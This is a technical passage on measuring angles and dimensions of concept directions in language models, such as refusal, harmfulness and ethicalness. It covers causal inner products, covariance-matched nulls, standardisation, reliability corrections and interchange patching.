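where C is the covariance matrix of the vectors of all words in the vocabulary.

To see why this works, write each word vector, up to a constant, as a weighted sum x₁g₁ + x₂g₂ + … of separable concept directions, with as many directions as dimensions. If the weights are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, the covariance matrix is C = v₁g₁g₁ᵀ + v₂g₂g₂ᵀ + …, where vₖ is the variance of xₖ. Then gᵢᵀC⁻¹gⱼ = 0 whenever i and j differ, whatever the ordinary angle between the two directions. Using C⁻¹ is equivalent to whitening the word vectors (transforming them so that they vary equally in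 all directions) and then taking ordinary inner products.

Suppose the vocabulary has four words with the vectors king (0, 0), queen (2, 0), roi (1, 1) and reine (3, 1). The gender direction is (2, 0) and the language direction is (1, 1), with an ordinary cosine of 0.71. The covariance matrix and its inverse are

| C | | C⁻¹ | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.25 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | −1 | 5 |

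Multiplying (2, 0) by C⁻¹ gives (2, −2), whose inner product with (1, 1) is 0. If we delete "reine", every French word in the vocabulary is male, so the assumption fails and the causal cosine becomes 0.5.

The assumption is about words drawn from a list, not words as they occur in text. Park and colleagues accept that separable concepts may well be correlated in text. In the co-occurrence account, by contrast, those correlations bring the concepts' directions closer together.

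Park and colleagues tested the formula on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Most pairs were nearly orthogonal, and most of the exceptions were related concepts, such as different changes of verb form. The English-to-French direction also overlapped with French-to-German, but hardly with German-to-Spanish. Much of that overlap could arise because both directions involve French, just as subtracting the same neutral vector from two unrelated concepts makes their directions overlap.

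In LLaMA-2, most separable concepts were also nearly orthogonal by ordinary cosine similarity, but in Gemma 2B they were nearly orthogonal only under the causal inner product. The causal directions worked for steering in LLaMA-2. For example, steering from male to female raised the probability of "queen" relative to "king" without changing that of "King" relative to "king".

The theory is hard to apply to safety concepts because it requires pairs of single words that differ only in the concept. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry* points out that it is unclear how to find such pairs for truthfulness or sycophancy. Harmfulness has the same problem, since it is usually a property of a whole request.

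### Hierarchies of concepts

Male has a natural opposite, but "animal" does not. In 2024, Park, Choe and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to such concepts by representing each as a vector with a meaningful length. If mammals are a kind of animal, the theory predicts that the mammal vector is the animal vector plus a refinement orthogonal to it:

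animal · (mammal − animal) = 0

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, explain the idea in terms of steering, where replacing a bird with a fish should change the kind of animal but not the probability that the text is about an animal. In the later version of their paper, Park and colleagues report support from more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3, taken from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific.

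Hierarchical orthogonality predicts that related concepts overlap, because only the refinement, the vector added to "animal" to get "mammal", is orthogonal to the parent concept. The workshop version describes hierarchically related concepts themselves as orthogonal, which is easy to misread. If the animal vector and the refinement each have length 1, the cosine between mammal and animal is about 0.71 (1/√2). If the refinements for mammal and reptile are also orthogonal to each other, the cosine between mammal and reptile is 0.5. This is the shared-component model with s = 0.5 and "animal" as the common vector.

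### Whether random concepts look the same

Whitening might produce these results by making almost anything orthogonal. In the example without "reine", whitening turns any three word vectors that don't lie on a line into an equilateral triangle, so the causal cosine would be 0.5 for all of them. That value depends on the number of words, not on anything the model has learned.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry* makes this argument with a vocabulary of six letters in a space with at least six dimensions. Whitening can make the six vectors exactly orthogonal, and the predicted hierarchy then holds for any made-up categories. If we call a, b and c "bleggs" and invent a subtype for each, we find the same geometry as for animals and mammals. Real models have more words than dimensions, so whitening can't make all the vectors exactly orthogonal, but it can still make most of them nearly so.

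*Intricacies of Feature Geometry* found similar plots for nonsense categories that mixed words like "toaster" and "penguin", and for animal categories in a model with random word vectors. Words for joy and sadness also looked orthogonal, although one might expect opposites to have a negative cosine.

*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* made an earlier version of this objection. One of the hierarchy paper's researchers replied, pointing out that the plot of joy and sadness was made without estimating a direction for joy. When both directions were estimated, their cosine was 0.22. This is far from −1, the value for opposite directions, but about ten times the typical size for random directions in Gemma.

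The reply also reported new controls in which each concept was paired with a random parent. The cosine between the parent and the difference child − parent was then no longer near zero, so high dimensionality alone doesn't explain the near-zero cosine for real pairs. If child and parent were unrelated orthogonal vectors of equal length, the cosine would be −0.71. A value near zero requires the child's vector to contain the parent's vector as a component.

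Shuffling the word vectors still produced orthogonality, probably because the words in a child category also belong to the parent category. Suppose six words have orthogonal vectors of length 1, and we represent a category by the average of its words' vectors. Let p be the average for a parent category containing all six words, and c the average for a child category containing any three of them. Then c · p = 3 × (1/3) × (1/6) = 1/6, and p · p = 6 × (1/6)² = 1/6. The difference c − p is therefore exactly orthogonal to p, even if the three words have nothing in common.

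To remove this effect, the researchers estimated the parent and child vectors from separate words. The real categories were still orthogonal to their refinements, but the shuffled ones no longer were. The objection is therefore right that meaning isn't needed to explain why two whitened concepts are nearly orthogonal. However, it does not explain why real categories remain orthogonal to their refinements when the vectors are estimated from separate words.

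Nava and Wyart accept that the hierarchical pattern is real but offer a simpler cause. Words that are close in WordNet occur together more often, and they show that this co-occurrence alone nearly reproduces the pattern. In their model of a small hierarchy of organisms, the inner product of two words' vectors falls with their distance d in the hierarchy as 1.967 × e^(−1.235d). Dividing by the value at d = 0 gives a cosine of about 0.29 between a word and its parent, 0.08 between siblings and less than 0.01 between cousins.

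Because all these values are positive, the top eigenvector of the matrix of inner products gives every word a weight of the same sign. The next eigenvectors divide the hierarchy, first separating plants from animals and then making finer distinctions, such as between birds and fish. Nava and Wyart found this structure in simple word vectors and in those from Gemma's last layer. In their model, the refinements are only approximately orthogonal to the parents, even without noise. According to this account, co-occurrence explains both why related concepts overlap and why their differences are nearly orthogonal to what they share.

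### Predictions for refusal, harmfulness and ethicalness

Refusal, harmfulness and unethicalness usually occur together, but not always. A model can refuse a harmless request or help with a harmful one. Breaking a promise may be wrong without hurting anyone, and surgery hurts people without being wrong. Below, the ethicalness direction points towards what is unethical, so a positive cosine means that unethicalness rises with the other concept.

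If the directions were random, their cosines would be around 0.02 in a model with 2,048 dimensions. But real activations do not spread evenly in all directions, so the range of cosines for unrelated directions can be much wider, as the values of 0.41 and 0.51 in Reblitz-Richardson's chat models show.

The original superposition account predicts small cosine similarities between the three concepts' directions if the model has to read the concepts separately. The concepts are so often active together that any overlap would cause frequent interference. The account also makes opposite directions unlikely, because they would cancel each other on most harmful requests.

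Concepts that often occur together in training text should have directions with positive cosine similarity, especially if the model has few spare dimensions. Ordinary text often describes harmful acts as wrong, so the directions for harmfulness and ethicalness should overlap before safety training. An assistant learns to refuse largely through safety training, so the overlap between refusal and harmfulness should appear or grow during that training. Training on cases that separate two concepts, such as harmless requests that sound dangerous, should push their directions apart, because treating the concepts alike would produce errors on those cases.

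If two concepts are causally separable, their directions should have a cosine of zero under the causal inner product, however often the concepts occur together. This prediction doesn't cover ordinary cosines in middle layers, where researchers usually measure these concepts.

The hierarchical account applies when one concept is a kind of another. Fraud and violence are both kinds of harm, so their directions should share a harmfulness component and differ in components orthogonal to it. Refusal is a response to harm, not a kind of harm, so this account does not predict the angle between the refusal and harmfulness directions.

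A single cosine near zero would therefore be consistent with chance, ample capacity or separability. Comparing the same model before and after safety training would be more informative. Under the co-occurrence account, the refusal and harmfulness directions should move closer together, while chance gives no reason to expect their cosine to rise or fall.

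## How to measure angles and dimensions reliably

The measured cosine between the refusal and harmfulness directions depends on the model, but also on which prompts a researcher compares, which token the activations come from, how the coordinates are scaled and how many examples there are. Any of these measurement choices can create or hide an overlap, so researchers need to check their effects before comparing a cosine with a theory's prediction.

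### Matched contrast sets

A difference in means captures every average difference between two groups. If the harmful requests are longer than the harmless ones and more often about chemistry, the harmfulness direction will point partly towards length and chemistry. Any other concept whose contrast set has the same imbalance will look related to harmfulness. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) computed differences in means from a safety data set and found that the concepts these vectors brought out varied from prompt to prompt, which suggests each vector mixes several features.

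Matched pairs reduce this problem. For example, Reblitz-Richardson paired a request for help embezzling from an employer with a request for help handling the employer's money honestly. The two requests have nearly the same topic, length and grammar, so subtraction mostly cancels these out.

Matching is hardest for concepts that usually occur together. Suppose harmfulness adds a vector h to the activation and refusal adds a vector r. Comparing refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones gives h + r. A researcher who used this comparison for both concepts would get the same direction twice, with a cosine of 1, whatever the angle between h and r. Separating the two directions requires less common examples. Comparing refused harmful requests with refused harmless ones gives h, and comparing refused harmful requests with answered harmful ones gives r.

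Even a careful contrast set may produce a vector that captures more than the intended concept. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tests for this by adding a topic as a confound and measuring the cosine between the resulting vector and the topic's direction. Researchers could use the same test to measure how much a known confound affects their own directions.

### The common neutral group

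Researchers studying many concepts often subtract the same neutral group's average from each concept's average. If all the averages, including the neutral one, are orthogonal and equally long, every pair of the resulting directions has a cosine of 0.5. Ten unrelated concepts would then have exactly the eigenvalues of the shared-component model with s = 0.5, and a participation ratio of about 3.1. A researcher could report a shared component, or "about three dimensions", when the directions have only the subtracted neutral average in common.

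The size of the effect depends on the neutral group. If the concept averages have length 1 and the neutral average has length r, the cosine is r²/(1 + r²), which is 0.8 for r = 2 and 0.01 for r = 0.1. Anything that all the groups share, such as the chat template, cancels in the subtraction, so r measures only what is particular to the neutral group. These features partly average out if the neutral group is varied. For example, the average of 100 orthogonal vectors of length 1 has length 0.1.

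This probably explains the low average cosine, 0.032, between concept vectors in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which subtracted the average activation for the same 100 nouns from the activation for each of 500 concept words. Reblitz-Richardson found a much higher average, 0.53, for six non-moral concepts, which suggests that their shared neutral statements had something in common, such as their style, that averaging did not remove.

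Other fields have the same problem. *When normalization induces correlation* simulated three independent variables for 1,000 individuals and found that subtracting the third from the other two raised their correlation from about 0 to about 0.5. *Diversity by Design* (2025) describes a similar bias in experiments that alter genes, where different alterations seem to have similar effects because researchers compare them all with the same control cells. It concludes that the remedy is probably a better reference rather than better data. For concept directions, that means separate neutral text matched to each concept.

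Subtracting the average of all the groups has the opposite effect. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) calls this a common approach when researchers have no matched examples. If k group averages are orthogonal and equally long, subtracting their overall average gives every pair a cosine of −1/(k − 1), which is −0.2 for six concepts and −1 for two. In *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses* (2013), Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues simulated brain responses to faces and houses with a correlation of 0.3. After they subtracted the average response, the correlation was −1, as it always is with two conditions. They warn against interpreting such negative correlations as opposing patterns of brain activity, and the same caution applies to concepts that seem to be opposites after this subtraction.

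### Token position and layer

Researchers should record the layer and token position of each direction, because activations at different positions can differ for reasons unrelated to the concepts. In Reblitz-Richardson's study of OLMo-3, the main directions all come from layer 16 but from different positions. The harm direction comes from the instruction, the refusal and judgment directions come from the decision token, and the moral content directions are averages over all the tokens of a text.

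Suppose the harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction has a cosine of 0.2 with the refusal direction at the decision token. To interpret this, we need the cosine between the harmfulness directions at the two positions. If that is only 0.3, most of the gap between harmfulness and refusal could come from the change of position. Computing both directions at both positions would show whether it does, and the same check works for directions from different layers.

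Positions also differ in how many dimensions the activations effectively use. In OLMo-3, the participation ratio of the activations was 14.7 at the decision token and 40.4 for averages over the content of the text. This affects how large a cosine must be to be meaningful.

### Very large coordinates

Rescaling a coordinate changes the angles between directions. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but doubling their first coordinate gives (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6.

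The coordinates of a language model's activations often differ greatly in scale. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that a few fixed coordinates take enormous values at a very small number of tokens. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) found them mainly at the start of the text and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest values in Llama-3-8B and an OLMo model were 30 to 40.

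Changing the architecture may not remove massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested models with a separate, protected channel for computing their answers, and the outlier reappeared inside that channel. These models had at most 290 million parameters, so the result might not hold for larger ones.

Large coordinates change the angles between directions and also make the directions noisy. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and each group in a contrast set has 100 examples. The two groups' averages will typically differ by about √(100²/100 + 100²/100) ≈ 14 in that coordinate by chance. If the rest of the direction also has length 14, noise in this one coordinate makes up half of the direction's squared length. Two unrelated directions with this problem would typically have a cosine of about 0.5 or −0.5.

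Reblitz-Richardson measured how much one coordinate can matter in chat models:

| | OLMo-3 7B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest coordinate's share of the variance | 1.4% | 32% | 59% |
| Participation ratio of raw activations | 43 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Participation ratio after standardisation | 94 | 89 | 39 |

A ratio of 1.0 means that almost all the variance in Qwen lay along one direction, which presumably had several large coordinates. In the raw activations, two different moral directions in Qwen had an absolute cosine of 0.90, which Reblitz-Richardson attributes to the same outliers.

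*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) showed that a few coordinates can dominate cosine similarity and proposed standardisation to fix this. For each difference in means, we divide entry j by σⱼ, the standard deviation of coordinate j. For the weights of a linear probe, we multiply entry j by σⱼ instead, because probe weights scale inversely with the activations. The original method also subtracts the average activation, but *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) points out that subtracting a constant doesn't change a difference in means, because the constant cancels.

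The standard deviations should come from the same token position and prompt format as the directions. The large coordinate in Llama, for example, matters at content tokens but hardly at the decision token. Reblitz-Richardson also leaves out tokens such as the first one, because massive activations are common there and would inflate the estimates.

Standardisation puts coordinates on the same scale but doesn't remove correlations between them, so if hundreds of coordinates rise and fall together, one direction can still hold much of the variance. Whitening, which the causal inner product uses, also removes correlations, but estimating the covariance of 4,096 coordinates well takes far more than 4,096 examples. Standardisation can also distort the results by magnifying coordinates that barely vary or removing differences in variance that the model uses.

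In one test on Qwen, two corrections led to opposite conclusions. After standardisation, refusal overlapped with the moral directions more than the controls did (0.20 against 0.10). When Reblitz-Richardson removed the dominant dimensions instead, refusal overlapped less than the controls did (0.21 against 0.45 to 0.55). Neither correction is clearly the right one, so Reblitz-Richardson recommends changing the prompt format or token position in such cases. A result is more convincing if it holds both with and without standardisation, as the OLMo-3 results did.

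### How large a cosine could arise by chance

A cosine means little without a null, the range of cosines between unrelated directions. In 4,096 dimensions of equal variance, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√4096 ≈ 0.016, so a cosine of 0.10 is more than six standard deviations from zero. In 15 such dimensions, the standard deviation is 1/√15 ≈ 0.26, and about 70% of random pairs have an absolute cosine above 0.10.

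*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* compares directions for the same concept in text and images, and counts a cosine as above the baseline if it exceeds 2/√d, where d is the number of coordinates. This rule assumes that unrelated directions are spread evenly across all the coordinates. The 500 concept vectors in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* violate this assumption. With 5,376 coordinates, cosines between random directions would have a standard deviation of 0.014, but the measured standard deviation was 0.281, about 20 times as large. This corresponds to a participation ratio of about 12. Some of this spread must come from real similarities in meaning, because many of the concepts belong to the same categories. Still, a cosine of 0.10 between two of these vectors would be unremarkable, even though it exceeds 2/√d.

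A covariance-matched null accounts for the uneven spread of the activations. We draw random directions from a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix as the activations, so they tend to point where the activations vary most. We then compare the measured cosine with, for example, the 95th percentile of the cosines between these random directions.

The participation ratio of the activations predicts how wide this null will be. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. The inner product of two random draws has an average of zero and a variance of λ₁² + λ₂² + …, while the squared length of each draw averages λ₁ + λ₂ + …. The typical squared cosine is therefore roughly

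(λ₁² + λ₂² + …) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² = 1 / participation ratio

For the decision token in OLMo-3, this gives a typical cosine of 1/√14.7 ≈ 0.26. Reblitz-Richardson's simulated null has a 95th percentile of 0.41.

Neuroscientists have also used this kind of null. Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, recorded neurons in two monkeys as they prepared and then made reaching movements. The ten main dimensions of activity during preparation were nearly orthogonal to the ten during movement. To check whether this could be chance, they drew random sets of ten dimensions using the covariance of the recordings. The preparation and movement dimensions overlapped less than the random sets did. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* uses the same method with 1,000 random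 subspaces.

This is much stronger evidence for separation than one small cosine. Small cosines are common between random directions, so one alone doesn't show that training pushed two concepts apart.

The right null also depends on whether both directions are random. If we fix one direction and draw only the other at random, the typical squared cosine is the share of total variance along the fixed direction. When activations barely vary along that direction, as with refusal in OLMo-3, this can be far smaller than the typical squared cosine between two random directions. This may be why Reblitz-Richardson's null for comparing refusal directions before and after safety training has a 95th percentile of only 0.070, against 0.41 for pairs of random directions at the decision token. A cosine of 0.10 is above the first threshold but well below the second, so a study should justify its choice of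 null.

The null also depends on which activations are sampled. If half of the prompts are harmful, harmfulness may account for much of the variance, so random draws will tend to point along it. In GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model, Reblitz-Richardson found that activations at the decision token varied mainly between refusal and compliance. Many directions in a null drawn from such activations would partly represent refusal, making a real relation to refusal harder to detect.

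*SteerCheck* (2026) compares three ways to generate random directions. The first draws them evenly from the whole space, which preserves only the scale of the activations. The second draws them from within the eight main dimensions of the activations, which preserves the part of the space where most of the variance lies. The third takes the matched pairs in the contrast set, randomly reverses the sign of each pair's difference, and averages the results. This keeps the examples and the method of computing a direction but removes the consistent difference between the two groups.

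However, *SteerCheck* notes that these sign-randomised directions can still be aligned with the original. In the extreme case where all the pairs have the same difference d, every average is a multiple of d, and scaling it to length 1 gives either the original direction or its opposite. Every null cosine would then equal the measured one, except possibly in sign, so the test could not detect any relation.

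### When the null saturates

A covariance-matched null can become useless if a few coordinates hold most of the variance. Nearly all random draws then point along those coordinates, so their cosines with one another are close to 1 or −1. In the raw activations, Reblitz-Richardson found that the 95th percentile of the cosine null was 0.90 in Llama and 0.995 in Qwen, so a cosine of 0.8 between two concepts would not have stood out from random draws in either model.

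A saturated null, with cosines close to 1, can make related concepts look unrelated without any sign of an error. A study should therefore report the null distribution as well as whether the measured cosine falls inside it. If the null is saturated, the researcher can standardise the activations and redraw it, as long as the concept directions use the standardised coordinates too.

An extremely narrow null can also be misleading. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) compared a model before and after fine-tuning, and withdrew a result that had seemed to be 30.7 standard deviations from its null. The null came from the cosines for 15 pairs of runs, which took only three values, 0.9989, 0.9990 and 0.9991, because they were recorded to four decimal places. Their standard deviation was 0.000046, less than half the smallest difference that four decimal places can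 show. The effect was about 30.7 × 0.000046 ≈ 0.0014.

### Positive controls

A low score shows that a relation is absent only if the measurement would have given a high score had the relation been present. A positive control tests this by applying the measurement to a case where the relation is known to exist.

For OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson used three moral directions from moral stories, fables and everyday ethical judgments. The score is the length of one unit-length direction's projection onto the plane of the other two, and it ranges from 0 for a direction orthogonal to the plane to 1 for a direction inside it. Because the three directions are all about morality, they should score higher than random directions.

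The known moral directions scored between 0.52 and 0.64 when measured at the content of the text, above the random directions' 95th percentile of about 0.27. At the decision token, they scored only 0.40 to 0.47, below the random directions' 95th percentile of 0.557. In a space of about 15 dimensions, projecting a random direction onto a three-dimensional subspace typically gives a length of √(3/14.7) ≈ 0.45, so the moral directions scored about the same as random ones. Even a score of 0.1 for refusal at this token would not have shown that refusal was unrelated to morality, because the test could not detect a relation between the moral directions themselves.

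Standardising does not solve this problem, because a large coordinate is not the cause. The largest coordinate holds only 0.2% of the variance at the decision token, and standardising lowers the null only to 0.52. A researcher has to measure at another position or use another test. Reblitz-Richardson defines the refusal and moral judgment directions at the decision token and compares them by cosine. This removes the mismatch between positions, but the cosine still needs a null suited to a low-dimensional space.

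A low participation ratio suggests that a test may fail but doesn't prove that it will. GPT-OSS has a participation ratio of 12.8 at its decision token after standardisation, yet its moral directions scored 0.53, above the null of 0.48. Reblitz-Richardson therefore treats the positive control as the deciding check.

It also helps to state the smallest relation a test could detect. Reblitz-Richardson counts a cosine as detectable only if it exceeds the null's 95th percentile by at least 0.05. At the decision token in OLMo-3, the threshold is 0.46, so cosines of 0.10 and 0.40 would both count as "no detectable relation" despite their very different sizes.

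### Reliability and confidence intervals

Noise in the examples tends to make two directions look more orthogonal than they are. Differences in means are especially vulnerable because the two averages usually share most of their content, and subtraction removes that content but not the random errors. *The reliability paradox* describes the same problem in psychology, where the difference between two highly correlated measures is generally less reliable than either measure.

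To estimate the noise, we can split a contrast set in half, compute a direction from each half, and take the cosine c between them. If the errors are independent and nearly orthogonal, the reliability of a direction computed from the full set is

r = 2c / (1 + c)

and the measured cosine between two concepts is approximately

measured cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r₁r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two directions. Suppose the measured cosine is 0.3 and the halves of each contrast set have a cosine of 0.5. Both reliabilities are then 0.67, and the corrected cosine is 0.3/0.67 = 0.45. The correction fails if the two contrast sets use the same examples, because their errors are then related and can add to the measured cosine.

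Reblitz-Richardson applied this check to OLMo-3's refusal direction and a direction for the same contrast in the model before its chat training. Their cosine was 0.155. Both directions had a reliability of 0.99, so correcting for noise raised the cosine only to 0.156, and noise therefore doesn't explain why it was low. The cosine was also above the null of 0.070, which suggests that the two directions are weakly related.

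The mean difference can be reliable even if it describes most individual pairs poorly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures the average cosine between the individual pair differences and their mean. Suppose this is only 0.2 for 400 pairs. The squared length of each pair's deviation from the mean is then about 24 times that of the mean itself. If the deviations are independent, averaging 200 pairs in each half reduces this ratio to 24/200 = 0.12, so the means of the two halves still have a cosine of about 1/1.12 ≈ 0.89.

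A bootstrap gives a confidence interval for a cosine. We draw a new set of examples at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, recompute both directions and their cosine, and repeat this many times. Matched pairs should stay together in each draw. For the cosine of 0.155, the 95% interval was 0.147 to 0.162. This interval measures only how much the cosine would vary with different prompts from the same source. If every harmful prompt has the same irrelevant feature, the interval can be narrow around the wrong value.

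### Testing the number of dimensions

Estimates of dimension are also sensitive to the number of examples. Chun and colleagues show that the usual estimate of the participation ratio is too low in small samples. For P inputs and Q coordinates, they find approximately

1 / estimate ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1 / true value

If the true value is 100 and a researcher uses 100 prompts on a model with 4,096 coordinates, the estimate will be about 49. The 1/Q term applies when the coordinates are a sample from a larger population, as in brain recordings. In a language model, we can observe every coordinate, so we only need to correct for the number of prompts.

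This bias does not explain the low dimension of the decision token. With 240 texts, correcting for it raises OLMo-3's estimate from 14.7 to about 16 at the decision token and from 40.4 to about 49 for content, so the gap between the two positions grows slightly. An ordinary bootstrap is unsuitable for confidence intervals here because repeated texts lower the estimate further. Reblitz-Richardson instead drew subsamples without repeats.

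Another common method counts the dimensions needed to explain a fixed share of the variance, such as 90%. Reblitz-Richardson tried this in OLMo-3 on the differences between matched moral and neutral texts and got 385 dimensions. A subspace that captures a concept should leave out most of a random direction, but random directions, refusal directions and directions for a speaker's persona all scored 0.7 to 0.8 when projected onto this one. The subspace therefore mostly reflected the variety of content in the texts, not morality.

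Held-out data can show whether an additional dimension is real or only noise. If ten estimated directions lie close to a plane, a third dimension fitted to the same estimates will always explain a little more of them. To test it, we split each concept's examples into two halves and estimate a direction from each half. We find the best subspace of one, two, three or more dimensions for the first set of directions, then measure how much of the squared length of the second set lies in each subspace. Dimensions that capture only noise will explain hardly any more of the second set than random dimensions would.

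Chun and colleagues correct the participation ratio in a similar way. They multiply values across two sets of measurements of the same inputs, so that independent errors cancel on average.

This test shows whether a subspace holds for new examples of the same concepts. To test whether a whole family of concepts shares a subspace, we need a stricter version: we leave out one concept, find the subspace from the others, and measure how much of the left-out concept's direction lies in it. With only three or four concepts, even this is weak evidence, because leaving one out removes a large part of the family.

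### A checklist for published results

- Do the contrast sets vary only one concept, and does each concept have its own matched neutral examples?
- Do both directions come from the same layer and token position? If not, how well does each concept match itself across them?
- Does the result hold both with and without standardisation?
- Does the null match the covariance of the activations at that position, and is it well below 1?
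- Does a pair of concepts known to be related score above the null?
- Are the split-half cosines and a confidence interval available?
- For a claim about dimension, how many examples did the researchers use, and does the subspace hold for held-out examples and concepts?

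## How to test whether two directions act independently

A cosine compares two directions at one layer, but later layers can make the effect of one depend on the other. Suppose the directions for two concepts are the two coordinate axes, so they are orthogonal, and a later layer adds max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) to the first coordinate. If the activation is (1, 1), the first coordinate becomes 2. If we first set the second coordinate to 0, the layer adds nothing and the first coordinate stays at 1. Suppressing the second concept therefore weakens the first, although their directions are orthogonal.

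This influence depends on the input and runs only one way. When x₁ is 0, changing x₂ from 1 to 0 has no effect on the first coordinate, and changing x₁ never changes x₂. The cosine between the two directions can't capture either fact, because it is the same for every input and in both orders.

Overlapping directions can also act independently. The directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6, but later layers might read the first concept with the weights (1, −0.75) and the second with (0, 1.25). Adding (0.6, 0.8) then leaves the first reading unchanged, since 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0, and adding (1, 0) leaves the second unchanged. Whether two directions interfere depends on how later layers use them, so we have to intervene to test for interference.

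### Representational independence

Orthogonal directions can still affect each other in real chat models. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* reports experiments with two orthogonal directions that both influence refusal. Suppressing either one changed how strongly later layers expressed the other.

The paper therefore proposes a stricter criterion, representational independence, which applies to any two directions λ and μ. Let h be the activation at some layer. The directions are representationally independent if, at every layer examined,

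cos(h, λ) = cos(h with μ suppressed, λ)

and the same holds with λ and μ exchanged. Unlike orthogonality, this criterion covers non-linear effects and effects that build up over several layers. It also tests both orders, so it would catch the one-way influence in the example above.

Real measurements will never satisfy the equation exactly, so a study needs a threshold for how much change counts. The cosine can also change when the projection onto λ does not, because it depends on the length of the whole activation. For example, the activation (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.6 with the first axis. Suppressing the second coordinate gives (3, 0), which raises the cosine to 1 although the first coordinate is still 3. This distortion is small if μ accounts for little of the activation's length. Tracking the projection onto λ as well as the cosine would reveal it.

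Two concepts can also be representationally independent without acting independently on the model's behaviour. Suppose the later layer adds max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) to a third coordinate instead of the first. The first two coordinates then never affect each other. Starting from (1, 1, 0), the third coordinate becomes 1, but suppressing either concept keeps it at 0. If the third coordinate determines the model's answer, the effect of each concept depends on the other.

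The criterion covers only suppression. If the second concept is absent from an input, suppressing it does nothing, but strengthening it might change the first. The experiments also tracked the directions only at the last token, so they could have missed effects at other positions.

### The cross-effect table

A fuller test is to steer each concept in turn and record how every concept's reading changes. In the original two-coordinate example, starting from (1, 1) and adding 1 to one coordinate before the later layer gives this table:

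| | Change in first reading | Change in second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Steer first concept | +2 | 0 |
| Steer second concept | +1 | +1 |

The diagonal entries measure how much steering each concept moves its own reading, which shows whether steering works at all. The other entries measure the cross-effects. Because readings can have different scales, it helps to divide each column by its diagonal entry. An entry of 0.5 in the second row of the first column then means that steering the second concept moves the first reading half as much as steering the first concept does.

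The same steps starting from (0, 0) give ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so a researcher who tested only that input would conclude that the concepts are independent. The table should therefore cover several kinds of input and several steering strengths.

The readings must come from later layers or from the model's behaviour. At the layer where we steer, adding u changes the reading along v by exactly u · v, so the table would only show the dot products between the directions. Suitable behavioural readings for harmfulness, refusal and ethicalness are whether the model says a request could cause harm, whether it refuses, and whether it calls the act wrong.

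### Questions that set two concepts against each other

Steering towards harmfulness and steering towards refusal should both make a model less willing to help, so we can't tell which of the two a direction represents by measuring that willingness. A better test is to ask the model a question that it should answer one way when steered towards harmfulness and the opposite way when steered towards refusal.

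If we ask a model whether a request could cause harm, a harmfulness signal makes "yes" more likely, while a refusal signal makes "no" or an apology more likely. A direction that makes "yes" more likely must therefore carry something other than refusal. Zhao and colleagues use this idea in their reply-inversion experiment. To separate harmfulness from wrongness, we could ask the model whether the main problem with an act is that it hurts someone or that it breaks a promise. A direction for general badness should favour neither answer.

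This test measures only the net effect of a direction. If a direction mixes harmfulness with a little refusal, the effect of the harmfulness part can outweigh that of the refusal part, and the result will look the same as for a pure harmfulness direction.

### Interchange patching within a subspace

Steering requires a choice of strength, and a strong push can produce values that never occur naturally. Interchange patching avoids that choice by copying a value from another input. To patch along a unit direction v from a source activation s into a target activation t, we compute

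patched t = t + (v · s − v · t) v

For example, if the harmfulness direction is (0.6, 0.8), a harmful request with the activation (5, 4) has a reading of 6.2, and a harmless one with the activation (0, 2) has a reading of 1.6. Patching from the harmful request into the harmless one adds the difference, 4.6, times (0.6, 0.8) to the harmless request's activation, which becomes (2.76, 5.68). Its harmfulness reading is now 6.2, while its reading along the orthogonal direction (0.8, −0.6) is still −1.2. For a subspace with several dimensions, we do the same along each vector of an orthonormal basis for the subspace.

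We then compare the effect of the restricted patch with the effect of replacing the whole activation. Reblitz-Richardson did this in OLMo-3 with 23 pairs of matched requests and a three-dimensional subspace of moral directions:

| Part replaced | Change in refusal | Change in moral judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −0.083 | +0.046 |
| Moral subspace | −0.028 | +0.024 |
| Everything outside the moral subspace | −0.064 | |
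| Random three-dimensional subspace | −0.0005 | |

The moral subspace carried about a third of the full effect on refusal and about half of the full effect on moral judgment.

An earlier analysis of 11 pairs reached a stronger conclusion, that refusal depends on features outside the moral subspace, because one patch had a detectable effect and another did not. But whether an effect is detectable depends partly on sample size and noise, so a test can detect one of two similar effects and miss the other. Reblitz-Richardson now compares each patch's fraction of the full effect directly, with a confidence interval for the difference. A later test with subspaces of other sizes changed the interpretation again.

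### Controls

A large change to an activation can disrupt a model in any direction. If steering makes the model less certain of everything, many answers will flip regardless of what the direction represents. To control for this, researchers can repeat the intervention with random directions of the same length. When Reblitz-Richardson applied this control to reply inversion in Llama-3.1, random directions flipped many answers, while the harmfulness direction flipped none.

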